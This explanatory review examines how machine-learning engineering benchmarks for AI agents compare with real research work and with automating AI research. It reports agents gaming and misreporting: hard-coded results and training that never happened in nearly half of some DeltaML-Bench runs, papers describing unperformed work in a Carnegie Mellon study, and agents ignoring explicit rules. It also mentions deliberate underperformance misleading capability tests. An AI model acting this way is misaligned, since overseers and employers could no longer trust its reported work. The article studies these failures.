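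*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes the code and can ask a second model what to try next. The researchers trained only the second, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, on 1,000 requests for help from ten competitions, and rewarded it when its idea improved the result. They tested the pair on 51 other competitions and excluded the high-complexity ones, on which agents often failed to produce a valid file. Scores run from 0 for the worst human entry to 100 for the best.

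| Adviser to Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen before training | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen after training | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 |

The 11.5% improvement Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract is the rise from 56.6 to 63.1 in the best of three runs. On the average score, which excludes failed runs unless all three fail, the trained Qwen model only matches Sonnet as an adviser. Training made it suggest new features for the data more often and changes to model training less often. This shift could plausibly help in many competitions.

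An adviser can help an agent without giving it any ideas. On the 22 low-complexity competitions, Sonnet's advice raised the agent's average score from 69.7 to 80.1. An adviser that always gave the same reply, telling the agent to keep improving its solution, raised it to 75.0. About half of the gain may therefore come from not stopping early, but the exact share is uncertain because the scores are three-run averages without error margins.

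Together, the two studies are good evidence that such training teaches more than the answers to particular competitions. But both studies trained models on tasks derived from Kaggle competitions and tested them on other Kaggle competitions, so they show transfer only to new datasets in a familiar format. The models were also small or old, and larger ones might gain less because they already know more.

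### Methods that have to work elsewhere

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can invent a method that works beyond the dataset it was developed on. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, and each requires a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a training objective. The agent gets the code for at least three strong human methods. It can edit only the relevant part of the program, and it can't succeed by making the model larger. Its method then has to work in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes.

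For each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean across settings:

task score = (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K)^(1/K)

S₁ to S_K are the scores in the K settings. A method that scores 60, 60 and 5 has an ordinary average of 41.7 but a geometric mean of 26.2, so high scores in two settings can't make up for a low score in the third.

Each agent had 20 actions and three tests before its final submission. The table compares the two best agents with the best human method for each task. The human scores average less than 50 because different methods do best in different settings.

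| Area | Best human method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 |
| Time series | 42.8 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| Trustworthy learning | 45.6 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Average of all 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 |

Opus leads Gemini by about a point overall, but each is ahead in six of the 12 areas, so a different choice of areas could reverse their order. The gap between Opus and the human methods is less sensitive to that choice. Opus trails them in ten areas, and its average deficit across all 12 is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 if the areas are treated as a random sample.

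The comparison is demanding because the human methods are the ones that worked out of many tried over years of research, while each agent had three tests. The agents could also have scored close to the human level by submitting the best method they were shown, but the task was to find a new one. Both models now have successors, so the gap may have narrowed.

Lyu and colleagues write in their abstract that tuning is easier for agents than inventing methods. Their experiment supports this mainly for the weaker models. When told to make engineering improvements instead of inventing a new method, Opus and Gemini did about as well either way, while the other three models improved. Expert reviewers found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new.

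Whether an improvement carried over depended on how the agent searched for it. For most models, the gap between familiar settings and one deliberately unusual setting shrank as the agent revised its method. But when Lyu and colleagues ran much longer automated searches and showed the system only two of three settings, the search fitted the method to those two. Scores in them held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden setting fell.

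Agents also had difficulty choosing what size of model to experiment on. On five language-model tasks, they could divide a fixed amount of computing among models with 51 million to 345 million parameters before a final test. Small models allow more experiments, but their results may not hold for larger ones. Of five agents, only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom than with the standard procedure. This evidence is limited, because there were only five tasks and 345 million parameters is still small for a language model. The benchmark uses a reduced scale only if the known human methods keep their published ranking at that scale. This is a sensible check, but a new method could still behave differently on a larger model.

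### Seven tasks on one graphics card

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) has only seven tasks, compared with 140. Its name stands for one graphics card and seven research challenges. For each task, the agent gets a public dataset, a simple training script and 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 GPU. It can't use the internet, and it has to train its model from scratch on every task except segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image. The researchers ran seven agents five times on each task, for 245 runs in all.

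| Task | Measure | Starting script | Best average | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | bits per character, lower is better | 3.438 | 2.086 | Opus 4.7 |
| Image classification | accuracy | 34.3% | 69.0% | Opus 4.7 |
| Segmentation | overlap with the true regions | 0.660 | 0.832 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Molecules that inhibit HIV | AUC | 0.706 | 0.778 | GPT-5.5 |
| Forest types from tabular data | accuracy | 80.6% | 97.2% | GPT-5.5 |
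| Electricity transformer temperatures | squared error, lower is better | 0.384 | 0.376 | Opus 4.7 |
| News topics | accuracy | 79.3% | 93.2% | GPT-5.5 |

The overall score is the average relative improvement over the starting script. Opus 4.7 scores 0.302, Sonnet 4.6 0.293, GPT-5.5 0.287 and Opus 4.6 0.281. The other three agents, based on two Kimi models and Qwen 3.6 Plus, score between 0.188 and 0.233.

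Five runs per task give a fair idea of how each agent does on these seven datasets, but they are much weaker evidence of which agent is best. Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 0.009, and the standard error of that lead across the seven tasks is also about 0.009. Nearly half of Opus 4.7's overall score comes from image classification, where the starting script was especially weak. Without that task, GPT-5.5 would overtake Sonnet 4.6 for second place.

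The gap between the top four and the bottom three is much larger, but its cause is unclear because the two groups used different harnesses. The top four used harnesses from their own developers, while the bottom three all used OpenCode. Kampa and colleagues conclude that proprietary models outperform open ones, but Qwen 3.6 Plus, which came last, is also proprietary.

The benchmark has only one dataset for most fields, so its results can't separate the effect of the field from that of the dataset. A modest gain on the HIV molecules could mean that agents know little about learning from graphs, or that this dataset is hard to improve on. Kampa and colleagues suggest that agents do better in fields that are common in their training data, but seven tasks with different measures and starting scripts are too few to test that. The datasets are also well known, so the results don't show how the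 same agents would do on unfamiliar data. Four of the seven tasks are graded on validation data, which makes those scores weaker evidence of performance even on new examples from the same datasets.

### What a small benchmark is good for

People can read the runs of a small benchmark to find out why an agent got its score. In *1GC-7RC*, runs seldom failed outright. When they did, it was usually because a tool that speeds up training had renamed parts of the model, so the grading program couldn't load the saved file. In a table of scores, this would look like a failure at machine learning, but the mistake was in how the model was saved, and an engineer could fix it in minutes.

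In these runs, GPT-5.5 also typically stopped after half its time, and launching more experiments didn't necessarily mean better work. Qwen 3.6 Plus once wrote 36 training scripts for the HIV task, all with the same basic kind of network. Opus 4.7 usually launched five to eight scripts per task, trying several designs and then refining what worked. With seven agents this is only a pattern, but it suggests that a larger study should measure how much of their time agents use and how varied their designs are.

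Small benchmarks are also easier to repeat. Running the seven tasks once takes at most seven GPU hours, compared with up to 1,800 for MLE-bench, so an outside group could check the results or test a new model in a day.

A single clear success can also prove that a capability exists. Besides its seven competitions, EurekAgent wrote a GPU program for a matrix calculation that ran in a median of 2,005 microseconds. The fastest program from a closed public contest took 2,096 microseconds on the same machine. Xin and colleagues used the contest's original correctness tests and timed every program ten times in shuffled order. If the test and the timing are sound, this one result is enough to show that an agent can beat the best entry in that contest, regardless of how many other tasks were tested.

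Success on a few tasks doesn't show how often an agent would succeed at similar ones. Failures on a few tasks are even less informative, because an agent that fails seven tasks out of seven could still have a true success rate of up to 35% on similar tasks (the one-sided 95% limit). Estimating a medal rate near 70% to within five points either way would take about 320 randomly chosen competitions, more than four times as many as MLE-bench has.

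## How scores compare with real research and engineering work

Testing an agent on more Kaggle competitions would measure its Kaggle performance more precisely, but an employer wants to know how well it would do the company's own work, which wasn't chosen for being easy to grade. The direct test would be to give a dozen agents with known medal rates the same few hundred jobs from a company's backlog and see whether the agents with higher medal rates also finish more jobs. If they did, medal rates would be useful predictors even though the competitions leave out much of the work, just as an entrance exam can predict students' grades in subjects it doesn't cover.

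The available evidence is less direct. OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish work that its researchers give them. The DeltaML-Bench benchmark starts from real research code. A team based mainly at Princeton University had agents attempt two research questions whose answers weren't yet public.

### Work that OpenAI's researchers handed over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

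The rates also differ widely by kind of work. OpenAI's breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rates below for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

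| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. In the online shop, it would predict returns while the customer is still at the checkout. MLE-bench doesn't test this work. Some of the gap between 79% and 25% may come from task length, since checking on a training run could take much less time than rewriting part of a serving system.

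OpenAI measured its own agents on work inside the company. In a September report, also called *Research acceleration*, it described using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated its method for the November figures, so the two series should not be treated as one trend.

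An AI judge can be too lenient. If it recognises every success but also passes one failure in five, a reported success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 32.5%. Such mistakes are plausible because OpenAI's researchers found that apparently finished work could contain errors that needed substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Leaving out unclear cases adds more uncertainty. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

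The tasks aren't a random sample of research work either. People tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so the rates are probably higher than they would be if researchers delegated everything. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the rate without any improvement in the agents. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed in 52% of them at the rates above. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the same agents would succeed in 63%. Changes in delegation could also hide an improvement. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would tend to lower the rate.

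The measure is harsh on the agents in one respect, because it counts a task as a success only if no person stepped in. A new colleague who asked one question about an unclear request would fail by that rule. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI gives no rate for people doing the same tasks unaided, so we can't tell whether 46% is far below what an engineer would manage.

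An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if engineers can easily spot and discard its bad work. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Even so, some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", work that people have to check closely before they use it at a larger scale.

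### Half the time and four times out of five

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He compared time horizons at a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%. By that standard, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes for work inside Google. The horizons projected from benchmark results are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

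The size of that gap depends on two estimates by Naam. For the benchmark side, he extrapolated from a general capability index to predict the time horizon METR's test would measure, with the horizon doubling for every five points on the index. For the other side, he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Raising the figure is reasonable, since benchmark makers try to remove such tasks beforehand, but the size of the increase is a judgement.

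The two sides also measure time differently. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and as Naam acknowledges, an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A job that METR would rate at ten hours could take one hour for the person at OpenAI who usually does it.

The comparison looks quite different at 50% success. One can fit METR's time-horizon curve to OpenAI's two rates for each month. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands gives these rough values:

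| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which half of tasks succeed | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length at which 80% of tasks succeed | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's benchmark horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, about five times the October value of 2.2 hours. A difference between experts and generally skilled programmers could explain all of that gap, but it would not explain a 33-fold gap.

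The 80% values are much less certain, because they lie far outside the bands that OpenAI reported. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% length would hardly change. Still, the fit may explain why Naam found slow progress at 80%. The October curve is flatter than the March one, which means that agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. When agents often fail at tasks that take a person half an hour, the main difficulty is probably something other than length. It could be a missing permission, an unclear request or an internal tool that the model has never seen, all of which benchmark makers work hard to keep out.

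### Starting from somebody else's research code

Most Kaggle tasks begin with an empty folder and clean data. Each of the 48 tasks in *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) instead begins with a research paper, its public code, its dataset and its published result. The agent has to beat that result, using one H100 GPU. The tasks include detecting factory defects in images, predicting the properties of molecules and summarising news articles.

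The code is real, but it isn't a random sample of research code. From about 380 candidates published after January 2024, workers kept a repository only if they could install it and find the data within 15 to 20 minutes, and only if training would start on a single GPU. They discarded those with missing modules or inaccessible datasets. This filter removes much of what makes it unpleasant to get an old repository running. The remaining tasks are messier than a Kaggle competition but tidier than typical work with someone else's code.

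Each run gets a score for its relative improvement. When higher results are better, the formula is

score = 100 × (agent's result − published result) / published result

When lower results are better, the subtraction is reversed, and a run that doesn't beat the published result scores 0. A task on recognising gestures from wireless signals has a published accuracy of 93.94%, so even a perfect model would score only 6.5. A task on molecules has a published error of 0.065, and a run that cuts it to 0.052 scores 20. Average scores therefore depend heavily on which tasks measure error and which measure accuracy. The share of runs that beat the published result doesn't have this problem.

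Moukpe and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in two harnesses. One was Modular, a simple tool-using harness adapted from METR's work. The other was their own, ARG, which explores a tree of possible solutions, backtracks from poor ones and reflects on failures. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Harness | Runs per task | Hours per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
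| Modular | 4 | 6 | 9.4% (18 of 192) |
| ARG | 4 | 6 | 33.9% (65 of 192) |
| ARG | 2 | 12 | 49.0% (47 of 96) |

Both ARG rows used 24 hours per task, split into either four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs. The twelve-hour runs succeeded at a higher rate, but the six-hour runs produced more successes in total. Average scores were almost the same, at 10.3 for six-hour runs and 10.1 for twelve-hour runs. For someone who can check the results, four short runs may be at least as useful as two long ones.

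DeltaML-Bench's scoring formula sets no minimum improvement. Training results vary with the random starting point, so rerunning a paper's method might beat its published result by luck. Agents could also request scores while they worked. If those scores came from the data used for the final grade, some of the gains came from test-set feedback. A success on DeltaML-Bench is therefore a weaker achievement than "improved on published research" suggests.

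Moukpe and colleagues flagged reward hacking in up to 47.9% of runs in some configurations of the Modular harness, for faults such as hard-coded results or training that never took place. They flagged none of the ARG runs they evaluated. They checked for saved models, plausible logs and signs of real training, and had a language model read the records. However, they built both the checks and ARG, and they did not estimate how often the checks are wrong. An ARG run that saved its files in the expected form would pass more easily. Still, a rate near one half is too high to be explained entirely by how runs kept their records, and it suggests that an employer would have to audit such an agent's reported gains before using them.

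### Two questions with unpublished answers

A task that asks an agent to beat a published result still gives it a target number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

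Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to its language model, additional GPU credits, its own computer and open access to the web. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Without human help, the agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The reviewers objected to weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and prose so full of qualifications that they struggled to work out what the agent had done.

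Kirgis and colleagues spent more than 100 hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong, and describe the failures in AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

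Criticism didn't help the agents much. They had tools for reviewing their own drafts, and the reviews included many of the problems that human reviewers later found. On one paper, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

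They also stopped early. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, although their instructions encouraged them to use the budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. They ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. The same failures occurred in a check that used a different harness and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

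Two cases are too few to estimate an agent's success rate precisely. If an agent fails at two random questions out of two, the one-sided 95% limit for its true success rate is still 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also say that their team is known for a particular position in the debate on whether AI will soon automate AI research, and that they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. Those collaborators still disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they committed to an early view and couldn't use feedback.

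The study also has no human baseline, such as a new researcher given the same question and six days. Six days might not have been enough for a person either, and NeurIPS rejects most of the papers it receives. The detailed record of the runs is stronger evidence than the two rejections, because an agent that finishes with money and time left and a list of its paper's faults has made a poor decision, regardless of how a person would have done.

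It isn't clear that newer systems do better. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done. The most common faults included poor self-checking and noting problems instead of fixing them, much like the caveats in the shadow evaluations.

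These problems lie outside machine learning. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models being judged, and it did best. Human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The finding that no paper was complete is therefore more reliable than the exact count of dishonest papers.

### Beside the medal rates

The table puts these results next to a current medal rate. Its rows use different agents and different definitions of success.

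| Work | What counts as success | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competitions (MLE-bench) | At least a bronze medal | ScienceFlow, 2026 | 70.2% |
| Published research code (DeltaML-Bench) | A better result than the paper's | GPT-5 with ARG, 12 hours | 49.0% |
| OpenAI tasks of two to four hours | Completion without intervention | Agents in use in October 2026 | 46% |
| OpenAI tasks of four to eight hours | Completion without intervention | Agents in use in October 2026 | 35% |
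| Open research questions | Acceptance by the original authors | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 2 |

The table doesn't establish a steady decline in scores from artificial tasks to real ones. With GPT-5, a model more than a year old, the R&D-Agent harness won medals in 35.1% of its MLE-bench runs, about the same as its 33.9% on DeltaML-Bench with six-hour runs. DeltaML-Bench therefore gives no evidence of a drop for this model, but the similarity doesn't prove that messy code doesn't lower scores, because beating a paper's result may be easier than winning a medal.

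Medal rates and OpenAI's success rates both rose during 2026, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because almost every measure of AI performance rose over the same months. An employer should also be able to use a benchmark to predict which of two agents released in the same month will do better at her company. None of these sources tests whether benchmark scores can predict this.

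Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the agents stay fairly constant while the work changes. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but 25% of serving-code tasks. In the shadow evaluations, an agent ran hundreds of experiments without help but couldn't tell which were worth running. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.0 did worse when it didn't know how its work would be scored.

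All three suggest that success at one part of the job is weak evidence of success at another. An agent with a 70% medal rate has shown that it can train models, prepare data and raise a known score. Its success rate could differ when it has to launch a training run on unfamiliar machines or decide what a vague request means.

### Which omissions make a difference

Some of the work that benchmarks leave out may be easier for agents than the work they test. For example, OpenAI's agents did better at monitoring someone else's training run for problems than at any other kind of work in the first table. MLE-bench consists only of Kaggle competitions, so it leaves out monitoring, along with some work that agents do badly.

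The strongest evidence of a real weakness is in **judging when the work is good enough**. In Kampa and colleagues' seven tasks, GPT-5.5 typically stopped after using half its time, and in the shadow evaluations both agents stopped with more than half of their money unspent. On tasks with a known score, even a crude remedy helps, such as Zhang and colleagues' adviser, which only ever told the agent to keep improving. Without a score, more time may not help, because an agent that can't recognise a dead end will probably spend the extra hours on it.

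**Unclear goals** also lower agents' performance. *TasteVal* shows this on four tasks with the same model, and the shadow evaluations are consistent with it. People do worse with unclear goals too. It is plausible that agents' performance drops more than people's, but neither study measured both groups with both clear and unclear goals.

The evidence on **choosing the problem** mostly shows who does it now. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning was a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Its researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are employees' recollections of their own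 contributions, and people may give themselves too much credit. Agents also can't show whether they can set priorities if nobody asks them to. The shadow evaluations don't settle whether agents can choose problems, because Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents their questions.

The evidence is weakest for code that other people have to maintain. Researchers' complaints about software quality suggest a problem, and the 25% success rate for inference and serving code is consistent with one, since that code has to keep working alongside the rest of a large system. But a success rate measures how often tasks were completed, not how easily other engineers can change the code later. Researchers could measure that by timing engineers as they add the same feature to programs written by agents and by other engineers, without telling them who wrote each program. Medal-winning Kaggle solutions would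 be poor candidates for this experiment, because even the people who write them seldom expect anyone to maintain them.

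## What scores say about automating AI research

The online shop wants to know whether an agent can do an engineer's job. AI developers and safety bodies run many of the same tests to find out whether agents could speed up AI development. An agent that is good at training models and fixing code could help build a better agent, which could then help build the next one.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the concern. As AI does more of the research, people may understand and oversee less of it. Faster progress would also leave less time to notice and react to new dangers. Participants disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most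 useful for engineering tasks such as writing experiment code and fixing bugs, so engineering is a natural place to look for early signs.

Some developers attach safeguards to a model's ability to automate AI research. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for this ability. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

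### Ruling a capability out or in

A developer can cite a benchmark score as evidence of whether a model has a dangerous capability. A low score suggests that the model lacks the capability only if the testers drew out its best work, a process researchers call elicitation. A high score suggests that the model has the capability only if a model without it would rarely score that high.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model could greatly speed up AI research. If a capable model passes their test with probability a, and an incapable one with probability b, then

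chance that it is capable, after a pass = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

After a fail, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b. The table uses invented values.

| Test | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance it is capable after a fail | Chance it is capable after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, strong harness | 95% | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| Good test, weak harness | 50% | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Narrow test, strong harness | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |

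A weak harness is most misleading when testers take a low score as evidence that a model lacks ability. In 2024, for example, testers who had tried GPT-4o only with its weakest MLE-bench harness would have badly underestimated it. Short time limits, refusals or deliberate underperformance could also lead testers to underestimate a model.

Developers can also rule out a capability by comparing models. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is reasonable if Mythos 5 is below the threshold, but developers can't use the same argument for the strongest model.

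The test has to be hard enough that that model could still get a low score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. LessWrong user wunan quoted a critic who complained that Anthropic's AI research tests were all close to saturation, and that the company had offered very little else to rule out an imminent acceleration. Once a model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer show that the model is safe, though the score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

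A high score on a research task doesn't show that agents can automate AI research if their results don't hold outside the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment is good evidence that agents can design experiments to raise a given score, but much weaker evidence that they can find methods a developer would use.

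### A training program made 52 times as fast

Anthropic repeats one engineering test with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

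These numbers describe the program's running time. If the original took 52 minutes, Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes, the human's 13 minutes and Mythos Preview's one minute. On a logarithmic scale with the human result as 1, Opus 4 scores 0.79 and Mythos Preview scores 2.85 (log 52 / log 4). Mythos Preview's result is therefore equivalent to almost three fourfold speedups in a row.

Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that readers should not take it as a speedup of real training. A company that spends billions on computing has presumably already removed much of the obvious waste from its code.

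Anthropic puts more weight on the comparisons between models and with a person. The comparison between models is convincing because they all had the same task. The comparison with a person is less convincing, because Anthropic doesn't say how many people its estimate is based on, and a specialist could achieve more in a month than the 4-fold gain it estimates for a working day. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, which is fair for a day's effort, but the test doesn't show that this holds for longer projects.

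### Why research sped up much less

In September 2026, five months after the 52-fold result, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sign in the company's own measurements that AI had lastingly doubled its research speed. At least three explanations for the difference are plausible.

The task is narrow because someone else has set the goal, a program checks the answer, and each attempt gives a clear result. Other research work is less clearly defined, and OpenAI's success rates and the shadow evaluations suggest that agents do worse at much of it.

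There may also be bottlenecks elsewhere. If AI speeds up one part of a project, Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of time that part used to take and s is how much faster it has become. If coding took half the time and is now ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's code: if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Anthropic has already met one such limit. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. (Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.)

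The third possibility is a lag. Researchers need time to change how they work, and a new model may take months to train. A tool that reached them in April could have had little effect on models that were nearly finished by then.

Newer evidence partly fits a lag. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance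 accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the September finding. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one

The ends of the interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so they neither establish nor rule out a doubling due to AI. The choice of method adds uncertainty. Lorica notes that the estimate of total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

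Reviewers with access to much of the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. Reviewers can't use a 52-fold speedup on one program to settle whether the whole company works 1.7 or 2 times as fast.

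### What researchers expected in 2024

Two years earlier, researchers had to guess what solving such tests would mean. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) showed eight AI researchers sample tasks from evaluations then under development. In one, an agent had to replace part of a language model's design with sparse attention, a variant that needs less computation, then retrain and test the model. In another, it had to fix a timing error in GPU code. Owen works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, and the UK AI Safety Institute funded the interviews.

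Six of the eight predicted that an AI able to solve these tasks on its own would automate a substantial part of their working hours. One said it would automate 60% of their hours. The other two objected that their real work was harder and more open-ended, and one of them thought the sparse-attention task would save only "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Most of them underestimated how soon this would happen, and six of the eight doubted that AI would reach this level in the near future. The two most optimistic expected that, within five years, agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. By Anthropic's account, its agents were doing this within two years, and in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found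 the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. This is one success that Anthropic chose to report, but the work resembles Owen's second task, done on a live system.

The prediction about speed looks reasonable so far. If AI took over half of researchers' hours and the remaining work took as long as before, Amdahl's law would allow at most a 2-fold speedup. With 60% of hours, the limit would be 2.5-fold. METR's figure of 1.9 is close to these limits, although this may be a coincidence, since progress also depends on computing power and researchers can use their freed time for other work. The evidence doesn't refute the most pessimistic view either. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound, and METR's lower estimates would fit within it.

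Five participants also preferred measuring partial automation to asking whether an agent could finish a task alone. Two stressed reliability, which matters because experiments often fail even when they are run correctly. If an agent reports that a new design doesn't work, the researcher has to know whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake.

### Surveys, logs and ratings

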